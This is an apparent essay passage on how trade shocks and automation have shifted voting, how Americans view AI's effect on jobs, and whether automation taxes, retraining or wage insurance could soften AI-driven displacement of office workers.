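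In a 2020 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi examined how the China shock affected elections from 2000 to 2016. In places more exposed to imports, the conservative Fox News channel gained viewers relative to other places, campaign donations became more polarised, and voters became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Both kinds of county became less likely to elect a moderate Democrat. The economists called their evidence strong but not definitive.

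In *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, Che, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured each county's exposure to the trade liberalisation of 2000, when Congress permanently gave up the threat of much higher tariffs on Chinese goods. They found that voters in exposed counties instead moved towards the Democrats in the 2000s, compared with the 1990s. This gain disappeared after 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, reshaped the Republican Party.

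Che and colleagues attribute both turns to how members of the House voted on trade. In the 1990s the two parties voted alike. In the 2000s Democrats were much more likely to support protection, and in the 2010s the parties converged again. On this account, voters in exposed counties backed whichever party offered protection against imports.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since they use different measures of exposure and different starting points, and in both the Democrats do badly in exposed places after 2010. Later events also fit the idea that voters reward politicians who offer protection. The 2018 and 2019 tariffs did not measurably raise employment in the regions whose industries they protected, yet residents there became more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020.

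Which party would benefit from AI job losses probably depends on which one first has something to offer displaced office workers, so there is no good reason to assume it would be any particular party.

### Robots and threshing machines

Automation seems to have changed votes too, although it doesn't give voters a foreign target as imports do. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that support for Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in American local labour markets more exposed to industrial robots, after testing trade, offshoring and other explanations. They also calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

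In a related calculation, Autor and his co-authors found that the same three states would have voted Democratic if Chinese import growth had been half as large. Both results can be right. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many separate causes were each large enough to decide the outcome. The calculations reflect how close the election was as much as how strong either effect was.

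For Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured exposure person by person. Using someone's current occupation would be misleading, because a man who lost his factory job and now stacks shelves would count as safe from robots. They therefore estimated which occupations a person with those characteristics would probably have had before automation:

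exposure(i) = [Σ p(i, o) × a(o)] × R

p(i, o) is the estimated probability that person i would have worked in occupation o, a(o) is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is how fast the person's country was adopting robots that year.

In an invented example, a man with no degree who lives in a car-making region has a 50% chance of being a machine operator, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 50% chance of working in occupations that score 0.3. His average score is 0.55. A graduate in the same region has a 5% chance of being an operator and a 95% chance of working in the other occupations, so the graduate's average is 0.325. If the country adds two robots per 1,000 workers, multiplying each average by two gives exposures of 1.10 for the man without a degree and 0.65 for the graduate.

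People more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional cultural views and globalisation, although automation also interacted with these factors. Their earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), covers 14 Western European countries from 1993 to 2016 and also uses election results by district, with similar findings.

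It is less clear why the right gained, since unions and left-wing parties had traditionally spoken for industrial workers. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he suspected the decline of unions was part of the reason. Anelli and co-authors then studied 15 countries between 2002 and 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones, but unionisation did not clearly decline within the industries that automated. Most American office workers outside government have no union, so if Stanig is right, they would also lack that way to express discontent.

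Most English farm labourers had no vote in 1830. Threshing grain by hand had given them work through the winter, until threshing machines took that work away. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, labourers smashed the machines and burned barns and haystacks. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms to locate the machines, and found that parishes with them had far more riots. The machines were most useful for wheat, and parishes whose soil suited wheat also had more riots, so the machines probably caused the unrest rather than spreading to places that were already restless.

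Caprettini and Voth also found that machines led to less unrest where labourers lived close to manufacturing towns and could find other work. Labourers without a mill nearby had no such alternative when the farms around them were all buying the same machine. This is the closest this literature comes to testing a clustered shock, though the resemblance is remote.

### Voters who never lost a job

Displaced workers are usually too few to explain shifts of this size. In the towns from the earlier China shock example, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced employment by about 108 people among 14,000 working-age residents, or 0.8%. Even if all 108 had switched sides, the vote would have moved by less than a point. That figure understates the number with a personal grievance, because it leaves out people who lost a job and found another. Still, some of the change must come from people who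 were still working.

Fear of losing status is one likely reason. Thomas Kurer, a political scientist, used panel surveys to follow workers in routine occupations in three European countries. Support for the populist right came mainly from people who saw their position slipping relative to others, not from those who had become poor. Anelli and colleagues reported in 2019 that people more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with government and democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

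Another reason is local decline. After General Motors closed its plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, nearby suppliers cut staff or left, tax revenue fell, and residents could no longer think of their town as an industrial centre. Even a teacher there whose pay was unaffected lived through these changes. In Britain, Colantone and Stanig found that people tended to react to the general economic situation of their region, regardless of their own, which political scientists call sociotropic voting. Areas whose residents had close social ties to places hit by imports also leaned towards Leave, apparently because they heard about the damage from people they knew.

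Spillovers therefore widen the politically affected group in more than one way. In American towns that lost factory work, pay also fell in shops, schools and offices, which gave people outside manufacturing a grievance of their own. Other people were affected only by seeing what happened around them. If several related office occupations lost jobs at once, the group with a personal grievance could be very large. It would include the billing clerk who didn't get a raise because she had no other job to move to, and the graduate who never got an interview, neither of whom would be counted as displaced.

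Local decline may matter less with AI, however, because office jobs are spread fairly evenly and few towns would lose their main employer. Colantone said in an interview with Bocconi University, where he teaches, that imports led whole industrial districts to decline, whereas firms that adopt robots are successful and at least produce resources a government could redistribute. Steady, thinly spread losses would be less visible than a closed car plant, and might change votes less for the same number of jobs lost.

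### Reasons for doubt

Party loyalty affects far more votes than any of these shocks, and most voters choose the same party from one election to the next. An effect of two points can decide a close election, but researchers can see it only by comparing many places.

Immigration is the usual rival explanation for Brexit and for the radical right. Colantone and Stanig found that neither the number of immigrants in a region nor their arrival rate was associated with more support for Leave, except for immigrants from the countries that had joined the EU most recently. In the 2016 version of their paper, they found that attitudes to immigration correlated strongly with how people voted, but followed the import shock more closely than the number of immigrants.

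This suggests that economic decline can make people hostile towards others who did not cause it. Because economic motives may lead to cultural ones, researchers can't cleanly separate the two by putting both into one equation. Something similar could happen if AI shrinks office work and voters can't see the cause. The loss would then affect how they vote on other issues.

A more basic problem is that local election results don't show which people changed their votes. If a town that lost factories votes more heavily for the right, the extra votes may come from former factory workers, their neighbours or people voting on unrelated issues. The results may also have shifted because some residents moved away, even if nobody changed their mind. Americans aged 25 to 39 moved away from the zones most exposed to Chinese imports, and since younger voters lean Democratic, their departure alone would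 have made those zones more Republican.

The evidence that job losses changed how places voted is much stronger than the evidence about which residents changed their votes. *Small Dollar Donations and Globalization* (Bisbee, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a persistent difficulty for the whole field, and uses small campaign donations as evidence of what people actually do. Other research surveys the same voters repeatedly. Among Americans surveyed across the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, exposure to trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but had very little to do with how they voted, even in 2016. The European robot study also uses individual data but finds an effect, so the question is still open.

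### What Americans expect from AI

Opinion about AI has changed most sharply on jobs. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) compares the answers of 1,397 American adults, telephoned at random in March 2026, with answers from April 2025.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| AI is likely to increase it | 13% | 7% |
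| AI will not make much of a difference | 24% | 18% |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |

The 2026 margin of error was 3.3 points for all adults and 4.3 for the 800 who had jobs. If the margins were similar in 2025, sampling error can't explain either rise. Gallup found much the same trend, with the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rising seven points in a year, to 27% (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

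General unease about AI has grown on some measures but not on others. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports yearly Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2026. But between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share who think AI will do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their day-to-day lives and from 54% to 64% for education. The growing worry about jobs is therefore part of a wider rise in negative views of AI.

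The numbers depend on the question. Quinnipiac found ten people expecting fewer jobs for each one expecting more. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people took a middle answer when a survey offered one. The pessimism isn't only American. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

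People's worry about AI seems only loosely related to their experience of it. Among people born from 1997 onwards, 81% expect fewer jobs, compared with 57% of the oldest group, and hiring in AI-exposed occupations has fallen most for young people. But 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expect fewer jobs, although office work is far more exposed. Using AI may increase worry. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports that people who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job within five years.

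### From worry to votes

Few voters in the 2026 midterms said AI drove their choice of candidate. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said 1% of voters in a post-election poll named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. In the Associated Press survey cited in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters put the economy first, and about three in ten put the state of democracy first.

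Those figures probably understate concern about AI a little, because a voter whose daughter can't find an office job may well answer "the economy". The question's wording also matters, because people can call many things a major factor but can name only one top issue. In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

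Data centres were also where opinion turned directly into results. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and people in these places voted in similar ways whichever party they supported. Quinnipiac had found in March that 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 24% supported one, so here the polls were a good guide. They asked roughly the question that later appeared on the ballot. (The contests took place where somebody had cared enough to force a vote, so they aren't a sample of the country.)

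Opponents in the Quinnipiac poll chose from a list of three possible reasons, and 72% gave electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Among supporters, 77% named job creation. These results don't show a protest about lost jobs. Stanford's Nathaniel Persily, speaking at the event that Mills reported on, argued that broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. That is plausible, but the poll couldn't test it because jobs weren't on the opponents' list.

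Opposition to data centres led few people to vote for the other party. Most opponents voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted largely for Republicans. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). But the president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so these Democrats might have won anyway.

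Worry about AI is also not clearly partisan yet. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. When a concern is this common in both parties, a candidate gains from it only by offering something the opponent doesn't. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, admitted at the same event that there was no robust set of policy answers on job losses yet.

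Quinnipiac's finding that 70% expect AI to reduce jobs overall is probably a better early sign of future votes than its finding that 30% fear for their own jobs. British voters responded to what had happened to their region, whatever their own situation. But those regional losses had built up over three decades, and most Americans who expect AI to cut jobs have not yet seen that happen where they live.

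## Can slower adoption or compensation limit the damage?

Governments can try to limit the losses by spreading adoption over more years, or they can let it proceed and help the people who lose work. Slower adoption could do good even if AI eventually did the same tasks, because much of the harm comes from too many people needing new work at once.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, isolates the effect of speed by holding the final amount of automation fixed. In the model, displaced workers retrain in a system with a limited number of teachers and places. The number who finish each year is

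completions = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number of people in it, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. When ρU equals Z, people finish at 63% of the uncongested rate, and when ρU is three times Z, they finish at 32% of it. Some people stop waiting and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. Those who finish enter other jobs at about the same time, which lowers pay there and makes waiting less worthwhile for the rest.

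| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Displacement in the peak year | 2.6% of the workforce | about 9% of the workforce |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |

Levy Yeyati set the 8% rate to match data on past displaced workers, so the finding is that the rate more than triples when the same job losses are spread over only 4.4 years. This result assumes that the system can handle no more than 2.6% a year, the peak on the slower path. Governments could add places, but that would take time.

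Employers have no reason to consider that their layoffs make other firms' former workers wait longer for new jobs. In the model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs the others waiting a combined 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $77,000 if average earnings are $60,000 a year.

### The case for a temporary tax

Most economists who have studied slower adoption have treated it as a tax on the machines that replace people. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) starts from a weakness of income tax: the government sees what people earn but not what they could earn. If it gives generous help to everyone on a clerk's income, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn the same amount and collect the help too. Taxing robots narrows their pay gap, so the government can give clerks more help before engineers are tempted to cut their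 hours. In the 2020 revision, workers choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. The tax therefore helps older workers who chose before automation arrived, and it falls to zero once they retire.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that workers left routine jobs hit by automation at a rate of only 2.7% a year, so about three-quarters were still in them after ten years. A tax on the machines that automate these jobs supports the wages of workers who remain. It helps most early on, when few workers have left, and should fall as more leave.

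*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) supports a similar policy without assuming that the government wants to redistribute income. A firm compares the cost of a machine with its later savings, discounted at the market interest rate. A displaced clerk expects her income to recover and would like to borrow until it does, but banks won't lend to her, so she would pay far more than the market rate to have money now. Firms ignore this and automate too much. Slowing automation can therefore raise her income in the years when she is shortest of money.

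| Model | Recommended tax on automation | When it ends | What would remove the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% for a decade, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | After three decades | Separate taxes for each type of worker, or older workers who can retrain |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5–10% for the first ten years (1985–95) | Down to 1% after 35 years at the earliest | Aid that reaches only workers in disrupted jobs |
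| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 6.5–7% over a decade | After about 25 years | Workers who can borrow, or a government that can replace their lost income |

Taxing automation brings modest benefits. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation takes 22 years to get halfway with the tax, instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupation gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Lehr and Restrepo's tax eliminates a loss of 1–3% for routine workers. But when they applied the same formula to Chinese imports, the best possible tax only reduced affected workers' losses from 9.5–12% to a little under 9%.

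Rebelo and colleagues add that their plan works only if the government ends the tax when it promised to. In 30 years there will be another generation of workers who can't change occupation, and the government will want to extend the tax to help them. If young people expect that, fewer will avoid the occupations that machines are taking over.

All these models are too optimistic about a shock that hits several related occupations at once. Beraja and Zorzi model two occupations, only one of which can be automated. Lehr and Restrepo assume that all undisrupted jobs benefit equally, and that a worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move. Correcting this would probably strengthen the case for a tax. When Beraja and Zorzi made workers less willing to switch occupation in response to pay, the total gain from the tax rose from 0.20% to 0.29%. The gain was also larger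 when the pay gap opened faster than it had in the past. Their argument depends on workers' savings, though, and the borrowing problem is weaker for software developers and financial analysts, who tend to have more to live on than secretaries do.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason why firms automate too much: the workers they displace are also customers. If ten firms share a market equally and one replaces its staff, that firm bears only a tenth of the lost spending. In an illustrative calculation with many firms, they automate at twice the rate they would choose if they decided together. The argument is weaker for a single insurer, whose clerks buy few of its policies, than for an economy in which most employers cut staff at once.

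### What delay would cost

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish between taxing the use of a technology and slowing progress in the technology itself. A small tax deters only the use of machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they would replace, so the economy loses little and the government gains revenue it can distribute. Slower progress makes every machine less useful and raises no revenue. For both automation and Chinese imports, they found no gain from slower progress, even with no tax in place. Their argument for gradual adoption therefore doesn't support slowing AI research.

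Levy Yeyati calculated that for faster adoption to be worth its costs, AI must eventually raise labour productivity by at least 12.0% if only market output counts, or 7.2% if the free time of people who have left the labour force counts too. The simulations described earlier fall on both sides of these thresholds, with average pay rising by 3.5% to 4.8% in Carpena and Galle's model and by 28% in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario. Pay isn't the same as productivity, so the comparison is rough, but whether faster adoption is worthwhile depends on the size of AI's productivity gains, which economists disagree about widely. The calculation also gives a dollar lost by a displaced clerk the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder, so a fast transition can meet the threshold and still leave the clerk much poorer.

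Delay would also postpone cheaper services, such as bookkeeping, translation and legal help, and the people who can't afford them today would lose the most. Medical gains are harder to include in such a calculation. If AI speeds up the search for a treatment, a year's delay would mean deaths that later growth can't reverse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that decades of scientific progress could happen in years. A tax on replacing clerks wouldn't have to delay that progress, but it is hard to design. The same model can process invoices and help a chemist, so a tax on computing power or on all AI use would fall on both uses. Lehr and Restrepo's argument covers only technology that replaces workers, not technology that makes them more productive.

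If only one country slows adoption, it may lose the jobs anyway. The tax models assume that a firm can't buy the automated service from abroad. But an insurer could send its billing to a foreign company that pays no tax on automation, and its clerks would lose their jobs to imports.

A tax could even backfire. In Fofanah's simulation, unemployment rose more when AI was expensive than when it was cheap, partly because firms with cheap AI expanded. Lehr and Restrepo's reasoning suggests otherwise, since their tax falls hardest on the machines that save the least. One simulation is weak evidence against that, but a tax that makes AI more expensive without stopping firms from using it could still displace clerks while reducing the gains.

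### Retraining

If the government could pay displaced workers enough, most of the case for slowing adoption would disappear. But Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefits of their tax with wage supplements would cost about $19,000 for each worker in the automated occupation, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run value of the 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the American programme that paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring.

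TAA is still the best source of evidence on whether retraining works. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved more than others, so whether a group of workers got aid depended partly on chance. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) uses these differences to estimate the effect of the aid in a sample of about 300,000 workers. Those who took up the aid gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

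The annual gain had fallen to zero by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the skills went out of date, because the decline occurred only in states where training was short. The return on the full cost of training, benefits and lost earnings was between 0% and 9.1% a year, which Hyman regards as a lower bound. If vocational skills lost their value within ten years before language models existed, the skills taught in a short office course could lose theirs much sooner now.

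Training also helped people leave weak labour markets. In counties with high unemployment, it made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. But these moves were possible because other places and industries were hiring. If AI cuts clerical jobs in every city, training helps a clerk only if it moves her out of office work.

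Whether retraining helps also depends on the job market when workers finish it. An earlier evaluation of TAA by the research firm Mathematica found little benefit, but Hyman points out that it covered people who lost their jobs shortly before the 2008 recession. They trained for two or three years and then looked for work in a very bad market, while the comparison group could take jobs earlier. A clerk who spends two years learning bookkeeping while employers automate it would also finish training in a bad market.

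Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan concluded in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) that the budgets of American retraining programmes were too small to offset much of displaced workers' long-term losses.

Training that prepares people for particular employers' vacancies looks more promising. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, but cites research by Lawrence Katz and colleagues that found significant income gains from shorter programmes tied to specific sectors. These programmes place people where demand is already strong, so they would probably still work in a clustered shock if they trained people for nursing support or building work. They would fail if the target sector had few vacancies, or if so many clerks trained for it that there were too few jobs for them. Fan's estimates also suggest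 that many office workers would find it hard to move into such work.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of training and receive up to half the difference for up to two years. A billing clerk who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 could get up to $5,000 a year.

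*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people just under 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so the study subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) applications had failed. The sample had 76,500 workers.

Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young for the programme, who earned about $69,000. This was mainly because they spent nearly four months less out of work, and they showed no sign of settling for worse jobs. The programme paid for itself through extra tax and lower unemployment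 benefits. Data from Virginia in Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, suggest that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects, so wage insurance, which is cheaper and faster, may be better for many older workers.

It is much less clear that wage insurance would work when many displaced workers compete for similar jobs. The programme got eligible workers back to work sooner, but they were no more likely than others to change industry, so they still competed for similar jobs. In the invented example of five related occupations, four displaced workers compete for each opening. A subsidy changes which of them gets the job, but it adds no openings unless employers hire more when applicants accept lower pay. It could also lower pay for clerks who never lost a job, since their employers could hire subsidised applicants for less.

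Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the benefits were about as large in places with high unemployment as in places with low unemployment, which is some evidence against this worry. But the programme covered too few people to affect a whole labour market, and they warn that results could change if it covered a much larger share of displaced workers. A study of job-search assistance in France by Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that helping some job seekers made the competition harder for others. A Canadian trial of wage insurance had modest effects. It paid 75% of the gap between old and new earnings, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and a follow-up survey found that the main obstacle was finding a suitable job in time.

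None of these programmes reaches graduates who were never hired or clerks whose pay has stalled. Even among displaced workers, it is hard to decide who qualifies. Hyman's study was possible only because the outcome of an application depended on which investigator read it, and it is easier to establish that a job was lost to imports than to AI. If an office shrinks by not replacing people who leave and then closes after a merger, no investigator could say with confidence what caused the last ten job losses.

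### Whether compensation calms voters

Politicians have long hoped that aid to displaced workers would reduce pressure for trade protection as well as hardship. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists reducing that pressure among the goals of Trade Adjustment Assistance, alongside easing transitions and compensating for economic injury.

There is some evidence that aid to displaced workers reduced the political backlash. Margalit used plant records to show that voters punished presidents for jobs lost to foreign competition, and found that between 2000 and 2004 the punishment was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. The aid may not be the whole explanation, since places with active unions or local officials probably filed more successful applications and may have differed in other ways. The result also predates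 the worst of the China shock.

Later aid was too small to be a fair test of compensation. In the zones most exposed to Chinese imports, extra Trade Adjustment Assistance payments replaced less than 1% of lost pay. Much of the change in votes came from people who never lost a job and so could not have claimed aid. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 won votes without measurably creating jobs, so voters may also want something other than money.

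### What companies and researchers now propose

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, ties its policy recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and more support for people who have exhausted them. If disruption at that level exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, the company would also support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement". Its best argument for these is that a firm that slows down alone loses customers to firms that don't, so the rules have to apply to everyone.

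The proposal concerns how fast employers replace people. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes it as conditional support for slowing AI development, but the framework refers to AI's rollout. An earlier list of ideas from Anthropic included taxes on automation, though the company said the ideas weren't necessarily its own positions.

The unemployment trigger is the weakest part. The unemployment rate missed most of the people put out of work by Chinese imports, because they had stopped looking for jobs. Levy Yeyati predicts that workers will also stop looking when AI adoption is fast. Employers have so far adjusted to AI mostly by hiring less, which can hurt young people for years before unemployment approaches 10%. Anthropic says governments should watch participation, wages and underemployment too, but doesn't say what levels would justify action. Windfall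 Trust argues that hiring rates would give an earlier warning.

Some of the tools would also protect current staff while shifting more of the burden onto people who don't yet have a job. Tax credits for keeping staff, or the severance payments that Beraja and Zorzi suggest as an alternative to a tax, make dismissals more expensive, and a firm can avoid that cost by leaving vacancies unfilled.

OpenAI argues in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that small changes to existing policy won't be enough. Its proposals include payments to citizens from AI-driven growth and a safety net that expands automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). There is a strong case for automatic expansion, because Congress has often been slow to extend benefits in recessions. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep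 People First?'* objects that OpenAI would also tie some aid to particular industries, as the now-defunct Trade Adjustment Assistance program did. Industry-based aid would suit AI even less than it suited trade, because the same clerical work is done in hospitals, banks and warehouses.

Other proposals don't try to change the pace of adoption. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers several long-term scenarios. Windfall Trust reports that it favours measures that would be useful in any of them, such as a limited, modernised version of TAA. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists speed as one of three principles for adjustment aid and recommends combining compensation with help in finding new work. This approach is attractive because governments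 don't need to predict how fast AI will spread or decide which uses of it to discourage.

The most direct arguments against a slowdown come from a debate about AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China limit computing power under a verified agreement. According to Windfall Trust, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks that central control of computing and research for several years would be too heavy-handed and leave too little room for experiment. He also doubts that AI will spread as quickly as the plan assumes. If it spreads more slowly, ordinary turnover could absorb most of the job losses, and a slowdown would reduce output for little benefit. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, worries that holding back algorithms while computing power grows would make progress far more sudden if the agreement collapsed.

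Davidson's concern also applies to jobs. If a government banned firms from automating office work for five years while AI kept improving, employers could make five years of cuts as soon as the ban ended, and more displaced clerks would be looking for work at once than if the government had not intervened. A tax on automation that starts low and fades over a decade or more avoids that sudden wave of cuts, but only if governments introduce it before most firms have automated.
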